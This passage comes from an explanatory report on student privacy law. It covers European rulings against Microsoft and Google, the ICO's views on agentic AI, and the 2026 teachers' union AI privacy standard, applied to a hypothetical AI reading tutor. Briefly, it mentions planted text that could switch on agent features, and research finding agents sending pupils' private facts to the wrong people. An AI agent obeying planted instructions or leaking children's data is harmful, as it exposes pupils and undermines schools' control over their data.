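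Microsoft appealed the first decision in November 2025, and noyb's log still listed the case as pending in January 2026. After the second decision, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the product met all required data protection standards and that the company was reviewing the ruling, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis.

### When the school is controller only on paper

Microsoft tried to leave the controller's duties with schools, but in Austria this protected neither Microsoft nor the school, which has to answer for data it could not access. The order cannot give the school that access, so the school's compliance still depends on Microsoft. In Denmark, the municipalities had to answer for subprocessors that Google had chosen.

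There is good reason to hold schools responsible, since they choose the product and pupils usually cannot refuse it. A school that could escape responsibility by not asking questions would have little reason to ask them. But a village school cannot audit Microsoft or renegotiate its standard terms. Datatilsynet accepts neither a supplier's market position nor the use of a standard product as an excuse, but it encourages municipalities that use the same system to assess the risks together. KL's work shows that this can succeed, although Google's concession came more than a year and a half after the 2022 orders.

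The decisions also leave suppliers with different incentives. If a regulator acts only against the school, the supplier loses out only if the school stops buying. The Austrian authority's order, if upheld on appeal, gives Microsoft a duty of its own.

### The UK regulator's report on AI agents

Neither case involved an AI agent. An agent would add suppliers and make their work harder to follow. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined this problem in *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (January 2026). The report contains early thinking and is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out.

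The ICO holds that an organization that deploys an AI agent remains responsible for the agent's use of personal data, even when nobody approved a particular step. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, its report's main chapter on compliance, the regulator writes that AI systems "are not and should not be considered as legal entities".

Responsibility is harder to assign because each tool an agent uses can bring in another supplier. The ICO lists the division of controller and processor roles across this chain as a new risk but gives no rule for deciding who holds which role. It doubts that leaving governance to end users will always work, so suppliers may need to build in controls before they release an agent. That position is closer to the Austrian order than to the Danish decisions.

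The ICO also warns that organizations may define an agent's purposes too broadly because they do not know in advance what it will do. "Supporting pupils' learning" would cover almost anything the reading tutor might do with a child's record. The ICO recommends defining a purpose for each stage of processing. The tutor could then look up a pupil's reading level to choose a suitable book, and write a summary of the session to tell her teacher what she practised, but neither purpose would justify storing the reason her mother is in hospital.

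Narrow purposes also help limit agents' access to data they don't need, another of the ICO's concerns. An agent connected to an unnecessary database may read the personal information in it. The ICO suggests letting users choose which tools and databases an agent can reach, masking personal data, and requiring a person's approval before the agent opens personal information. For an AI tutor, the district should make these choices, because a ten-year-old cannot judge them and a teacher with 25 pupils cannot approve every lookup.

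Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) says that an agent's complex data flows can also make one person's data hard to find or correct, and that an error can spread from one tool to the next. Suppose the tutor wrongly infers that a pupil has dyslexia, saves this in a note and emails it to her teacher. Correcting the note would not correct the email. The inference is also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, even though nobody set out to collect it.

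### Who answers the mother's request

If the district and its tutor were in Europe, the district would probably rely on its public task of teaching as its legal basis for using the pupil's data, so it would not need an equivalent of American school authorization. If the pupil's mother asked for a copy of everything held about her daughter, the district would normally have one month to answer. The roles in the table are inferences from the GDPR and the two cases, and assume that the vendor and the model provider use the data only to run the tutor.

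| Who holds data | What it holds | Likely role | Who must answer the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | School record, messages to the teacher | Controller | The district |
| Vendor | Transcripts, notes, tool logs | Processor | The district, using copies from the vendor |
| Model provider | Prompts from the last 30 days | Subprocessor | The district, through the vendor |
| Search company | The words the tutor searched for | Usually a controller | The search company, for its own records |

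If the vendor used the transcripts to develop a separate product, it would become a controller for that use and would have to answer the mother directly. The district would also need authority to hand over the transcripts for that purpose, which it probably would not have under the Danish reasoning. A provider that keeps prompts to detect abuse may also be a controller for those logs. Datatilsynet accepted security as a purpose, but the data it considered was mostly about how pupils used their laptops, which reveals much less than a child's conversations.

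The mother should not have to work this out. The district chose the tutor and can check that she is the parent, so it should accept the whole request and collect the answers. The Austrian father made no progress because each organization he approached held only part or none of the information.

If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, the district has to pass a request on quickly. If it takes 25 days, only five of the 30 days logged at the time of the request remain. A vendor that can export one pupil's prompts from its own logs avoids this problem, because everything the provider received came from the vendor.

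The search company may truthfully reply that it cannot find the girl, since a well-designed query does not identify her. The vendor's tool log would then be the only record linking her to the search. The district also needs that log because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a person who asks who has received her data is generally entitled to the recipients' actual names, so a category such as "online search tools" would not be enough. If the tutor chooses its own tools, the list of recipients may differ for every pupil, so the vendor has to record them for each call.

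A request for deletion could have a different result. The GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data that a public body needs for its public task, so the district could keep the girl's reading level while she is at the school. But the district would have trouble showing that it needs a note about her mother's illness to teach her to read.

The district also has to be able to stop a new supplier from receiving pupils' data. Under the GDPR, a processor must get the controller's authorization for subprocessors and give it a chance to object to changes. Suppose the vendor has promised the district 30 days' notice, but the model provider gives the vendor only 15 days' notice of a new cloud host. The vendor cannot keep its promise, and pupils' words may reach the host before the district has read the notice. If the provider had to give 45 days' notice, the vendor could spend 15 days assessing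 the change and still give the district its 30.

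## The 2026 Microsoft agreement with the teachers' unions

European law gives a school district the right to object to a new supplier, but an American district mostly has to negotiate for that right in its contract. Few districts can bargain alone with a company the size of Microsoft. In September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, and its New York City affiliate agreed with Microsoft on terms that any American district can add to its own contract. The National Academy for AI Instruction's 31-page *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) includes specific rules for AI agents and their memory.

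### Who signs and how a district joins

The Academy, the AFT's training center for teachers, signed for the union side. According to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026), it began in 2025 as a five-year, $23 million partnership between the AFT and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Academy, which polices the standard, therefore depends partly on companies it may have to discipline. Microsoft signed on 7 September. Anthropic joined on 10 November, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026).

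A district gets the protections in four steps:

1. It asks a company that has signed. Microsoft has accepted requests since 1 November.
2. The company adds the protections to the district's existing contract. The wording may differ from the standard's if the protections are at least as strong.
3. The district chooses its settings, such as how long to keep conversations and which features each grade can use.
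4. The district can then enforce the protections like any other term of its contract.

The agreement binds Microsoft only for a customer "who has opted in", and the company's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, describes districts adding the terms to their contracts. But according to *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the protections would take effect for every district on 1 November, whether or not the district acted.

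Few districts seem to have done so. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* that on 2 December a Microsoft executive, Justin Spelhaug, said about two dozen had "expressed interest". The country has roughly 13,000 districts, and no count of actual adoptions had appeared by then.

### What happens after a breach

If Microsoft breaks a term, a district can seek whatever damages the contract allows, and it can end the contract if Microsoft fails to fix a material breach. The standard sets no minimum for damages, and software contracts often cap them, so a district should check its contract for a cap before relying on this remedy. The standard gives parents no right to sue.

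The Academy can expel Microsoft from the standard and announce the expulsion, which Microsoft must post on its website. But it must first allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, and it cannot expel a company that is working diligently to do so. The Academy, the AFT or a district can still go to court immediately to stop prohibited training or other continuing harm.

The agreement with the Academy lasts two years, and Microsoft can leave on 60 days' notice. Expelling Microsoft does not cancel terms already in a district's contract. Those terms generally stay fixed only for the length of a subscription, so a district should also write them into its renewal.

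Two clauses conflict on breaches discovered after a contract ends. One requires the company to report a breach for as long as it holds the data. The other ends that duty after two years or when the company no longer holds the data, whichever comes first. The attackers who breached Illuminate took a former client's records that were almost ten years old, so a district should specify that the first clause applies.

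### The rules for agents

The standard treats an AI feature as agentic if it can take, approve or change actions for a user instead of only supplying information. Its main rules are these:

- A district must be able to switch off every such feature for pupils, including sending messages, submitting work and accessing other companies' systems.
- "Externally consequential" features that act for pupils outside the provider's own systems stay off until a district administrator turns them on.
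- A district that turns a feature on must give explicit approval, and the feature must have limited permissions, "appropriate human oversight" and a complete log.
- An AI system may not make decisions for pupils or teachers unless a person can review them meaningfully or approve them in advance.
- Features that detect harm, such as bullying or self-harm, may run by default. They may not take an externally consequential action by themselves without human review or controls the district has approved.

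Keeping a feature off by default protects a pupil better than an instruction to the model, because planted text cannot turn the feature on. It also leaves the decision to an administrator, which is consistent with the FTC's guidance on school authorization. However, the standard does not define "externally consequential", and the boundary of Microsoft's own systems includes email, messaging and file storage. The table assumes that Microsoft itself ran the reading tutor, and its answers are inferences from the text.

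| What the tutor does for the pupil | Off until an administrator turns it on? |
|---|---|
| Emails her mother at an outside address | Yes |
| Submits her homework to another company's platform | Yes |
| Messages her teacher in Microsoft Teams | Probably not, since the message stays in Microsoft's systems |
| Shares her story with a classmate's Microsoft account | Probably not, for the same reason |
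| Searches the web through another company | Unclear, since the search changes nothing outside but sends out her words |

A district should list the actions it wants turned off, regardless of where the data goes, because a message to the wrong classmate can hurt a child as much as an email to a stranger.

The standard also doesn't define appropriate oversight. A teacher who had to approve every message for 25 pupils would soon approve them without reading, and checking the log once a week would reveal leaks only after they had happened. A district could require approval for messages that leave the school and review a sample of the rest. No term requires a provider to measure how often its agent sends private facts to the wrong person, although researchers have found such leaks even in tasks that agents completed successfully.

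The default applies only to actions taken for pupils. Teachers' agents can handle more data about more children. The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude for Teachers* describes a free product that can analyze student data and run scheduled reviews of assessments. The rule on approval, permissions and logs could also cover staff, but its wording is ambiguous. A district can settle this by extending the rule to any agent that reads pupils' records.

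### Assessing new features

Before it activates a material new feature, the company must complete a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the risks to users' data. A change is material if it is reasonably likely to increase the risk to pupils' privacy or safety, for example by collecting new kinds of data, using old data for a new purpose or giving an agent more authority. The agreement is more useful here than the COPPA Rule, which does not define "material". If the tutor's vendor had signed the agreement, adding web search in January would probably have required an assessment.

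Microsoft assesses itself under its own standard practices and shows the result to a district only on request and in confidence. For most new features, the district gets notice and a way to change the settings. A feature can therefore arrive switched on, and a district that misses the notice accepts it by default. The Academy's checklist mentions "required 30-day notices", but the rule on new features sets no notice period. A district should add one and require that new features for pupils under 13 start switched off.

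### Memory and deletion

The standard defines memory as anything a product saves about a user between sessions, including stored facts, profiles and conversation summaries. It also protects any AI output tied to a pupil. The tutor's note "seems anxious, keep sessions short" would fall under both definitions, which settles a question the Alexa order left open to argument.

Pupils must be able to see in plain language what the product remembers about them, erase it and use the product without memory. For younger children, a parent acts through the district. Microsoft may use the memory only to serve that pupil. Erasure "must be real and permanent, not just hidden from view", which rules out what Amazon did when it removed transcripts from parents' screens but kept the text. A district must also switch off any memory that its own retention settings do not control.

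The deadlines for deletion are much weaker. After a district orders deletion, the company has 180 days to remove the data from active systems. Backups may last up to another 180 days if that period starts when the active copy disappears, which the text leaves unclear. Suppose the pupil's mother asked on 20 March 2026 for the remark about the hospital to be erased, and the district passed on her request that day:

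| Copy | Latest deletion date |
|---|---|
| Active systems | 16 September 2026 |
| Backups, if both periods start together | 16 September 2026 |
| Backups, if the second period follows the first | 15 March 2027 |

Microsoft could delete data much faster than the 180-day deadline requires, and the standard lets a district set shorter retention periods in advance. Those settings matter more than the deadline, because the 180 days begin only when someone orders deletion. The text refers to a "maximum retention period" but never specifies one, so a district that sets no schedule could accumulate years of conversations, as Amazon's customers did when they left Alexa's default setting unchanged.

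Legal holds and safety investigations can delay deletion further. The standard also requires the company to keep its records of access to pupils' data for at least 180 days, so a log that repeated the tutor's message to the teacher would preserve the remark about the hospital. The log should record when the tutor sent the message and to whom, without copying the text.

The standard also recognizes zero data retention, under which the school must keep any records it needs. This option is now harder to get for some of the strongest models, so the district should record which models it covers.

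### The training ban and its exception

Microsoft may not use pupils' or educators' data to train, test or improve any AI model. The ban covers prompts, files and behavior, even with names removed. It binds subprocessors, applies to data collected before the agreement, and continues indefinitely after the contract ends. It does not require anyone to destroy a model already trained on such data.

The training ban is clearer than COPPA, which may require only general consent when a company trains on data it collected itself. The ban changes little for some products, though. Anthropic, for example, had already excluded teachers' conversations from training, according to its *Claude for Teachers*. A district that adds the ban to its contract has a direct claim if the company breaks it.

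The agreement makes one exception, for safety and security. If a pupil hinted at abuse, Microsoft could analyze the conversation, keep it for as long as that purpose reasonably required, and use it to improve the software that detects abuse. Microsoft would have to use the minimum data necessary and, if challenged, prove that it met every condition.

That limit is easy to apply when a separate program looks for danger. But the standard also allows a company to build safety functions into a broader model. If the same model answers pupils and detects abuse, training it to detect abuse also changes the weights it uses to answer pupils. A district could ask the company to use pupils' words only to train separate detection software.

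Outsiders will have trouble checking whether these commitments are kept. ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) reports that the AFT described the agreement as requiring third-party audits. But the required certifications mainly cover a company's systems for managing security, privacy and AI, and Microsoft does not expect to obtain the AI management certification until the end of 2027. The main assurance for the training ban is a yearly statement signed by a senior officer, which the company must provide only if the Academy asks. Records of data used under the safety exception must be available for review.

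### What the standard leaves out

The largest gap is in the definition of a covered product, which must be primarily designed and marketed for education. The standard excludes general-purpose search, communication, cloud and workplace-assistance products, even when schools buy them. It does not list which Microsoft products qualify, so a dispute over a child's chat could start with whether the contract applied. The coverage of Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant, could plausibly be disputed in this way. Administrators can limit pupils to a study mode that blocks its general-purpose features, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026). Using that mode would strengthen the case that pupils were using an educational product, but a district should still have Microsoft name every covered product in the contract.

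If the reading tutor's vendor rented a model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft's signature would not protect the pupils, because the standard excludes cloud products and the vendor has not signed. The district could still copy the terms into its contract with the vendor, and the vendor would then be responsible for its suppliers.

The second gap is in the rules on usage data. The agreement defines "telemetry" as technical and operational data that no longer identifies anyone, and lets companies use it to improve their products. They may not use it to train generative models, profile pupils or advertise. However, the definition does not mention training other kinds of model, such as one that predicts which feature a pupil will open next. Denmark's regulator refused to let schools give Google similar data to improve its products.

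Sparks illustrates the risk with three texts. One teacher uploads lesson plans for pupils with a type of dyslexia. A pupil uploads an essay that shows signs of the same disability and describes a family fight on holiday in Maine. Another teacher asks for help writing to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine. An AI tool might combine the three to identify the child. But these texts are poor examples of telemetry, because the standard protects prompts and uploaded files even after a company has removed the names. Usage records from a small district pose a more realistic risk, since only one pupil there may use the tutor in a particular language. The definition of telemetry excludes records that could reasonably identify someone, but the company decides which records those are.

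The third gap concerns parental consent for children under 13. A company must obtain this consent if it is a controller, but if it is a processor, the district must obtain it or disable the product. Microsoft describes itself as a processor and also makes schools responsible for "any required notice". Unlike Edmodo, which hid this duty in its terms, Microsoft states it openly and must give districts a way to record which children have consent.

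The division of work is reasonable, but it would not settle who is legally responsible. COPPA holds the operator of a service responsible whatever its contract says, and Austria's data protection authority rejected Microsoft's account of its own role in a school. The standard also contradicts itself, because another clause says it imposes no obligation on districts. Microsoft published a plain-language guide for families in December, but under the standard no one can rely on such guides as commitments, so a district should take the facts for a proper notice from the contract and the list of subprocessors.

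### Older contracts and their record

Districts had enforceable contracts before 2026. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of districts, state agencies and vendors, published its National Data Privacy Agreement in 2020. Once a vendor has signed it with one district and offered the same terms to others, those districts can accept them by signing a short form. New York's Education Law 2-d goes further by requiring protective terms in every school contract that involves pupils' data.

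| | New standard | Consortium's 2020 agreement | Education Law 2-d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Districts that add it to a contract | Districts and vendors that sign it | Public school contracts in New York |
| Use of data for AI | Training ban with a safety exception | No AI rule; vendors may use de-identified data to develop educational products | No AI rule; only uses the contract authorizes |
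| Deletion on request | 180 days | 60 days | Contract must cover what happens when it ends |
| Notice of a breach to the school | 72 hours after a reasonable suspicion | 72 hours after confirmation | Seven days after discovery |
| Agents and memory | Specific rules | None | None |

The new standard is much stronger on AI, but the older agreement requires deletion within 60 days, a third of the time the new standard allows. Because the new standard lets a district keep any stronger protection it already has, the district can keep the 60-day deadline, provided its contract says that the stronger term applies.

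The record of enforcement is discouraging. Illuminate broke the security and deletion terms in its New York contracts. Those terms mattered mainly after the data breach, when state investigators compared them with Illuminate's conduct and obtained a settlement. A single district would have had to sue to get the documents the investigators had. The new standard has not yet been tested in a similar way, and news coverage up to early December mentions no district enforcing it.

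Public promises without a contract have been weaker still. In 2014 the Future of Privacy Forum and a software industry association launched a student privacy pledge, which the Data Quality Campaign (2014), an education nonprofit, welcomed. Microsoft signed it, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft signs pledge to protect student privacy*. Illuminate also signed, but the Forum removed the company from the list of signatories in 2022, after the breach.

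### Critics and defenders

Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, praised the limits on data collection and training in the group's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), but objected that schools would have to enforce them, "which they are not in a position to do". He wanted industry-wide rules that state attorneys general and parents could enforce. He also feared that schools would mistake good privacy terms for evidence that AI helps children learn. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent quoted by Keierleber, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because it did not address pupils' learning and well-being.

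Defenders of the agreement mostly agree that a law would be better. In the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce ‘National AI Safety & Privacy Standard’*, union president Randi Weingarten argued that no government had "stepped up to do the real work" and that anything short of enforceable terms was "a wish list". Spelhaug likewise presented the standard as a stopgap until lawmakers act.

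Weingarten's claim about governments was too broad. New York's law already regulated school contracts, and the day after the announcement California's governor signed AB 1159, which bars school services from training generative AI on pupils' information. That law will protect pupils whether or not their district asks for protection. In most other states, the choice for now is between a contract and general privacy law. Golin is right that districts are poorly placed to detect violations. That is a reason to add public enforcement to the contracts, because investigators can enforce written terms too.

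His complaint that the deal covered only one company is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic has joined. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) expects Anthropic's agreement to make the standards enforceable in "thousands" of schools (*AFT, UFT and Anthropic Sign Binding AI Safety and Privacy Agreement*, 2026). In September OpenAI was still negotiating, and Google, the largest supplier of classroom technology, had not announced whether it would offer similar terms. Schools also use thousands of products from smaller companies.

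### The district bans

New York City and Los Angeles have banned pupils from using AI for a year while they study it. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, according to ABC News, though Sparks reports that it also covers most high schools. Los Angeles's ban extends through high school. Both districts plan to audit their technology contracts and AI tools, with a focus on data privacy. Weingarten supports both the bans and the standard. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the New York City union, wants trained teachers to examine the tools before pupils use them again.

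A school ban on AI tutors protects a child's data more reliably than any contract term, because a tutor she never uses cannot collect, store or leak what she says. She also loses whatever help it would have given her with reading. The ban does not apply at home, where she may use a consumer chatbot with weaker protections.

A ban on pupils using AI also does not stop adults from giving pupils' data to an AI system. The National Education Policy Center, a research group at the University of Colorado, criticized Anthropic for encouraging teachers to upload class rosters, diagnostic data and attendance records. In August, Anthropic clarified that uploading pupils' work without district approval might violate FERPA, according to Sparks. A district with a ban therefore still needs contract terms for the AI tools its staff use.

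Suppliers can also make it hard for districts to ban AI features. Keierleber reports that Google told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. Thirty-nine Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. Los Angeles has disabled the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. The new standard would not help these districts because Google has not signed it and it excludes general-purpose search.
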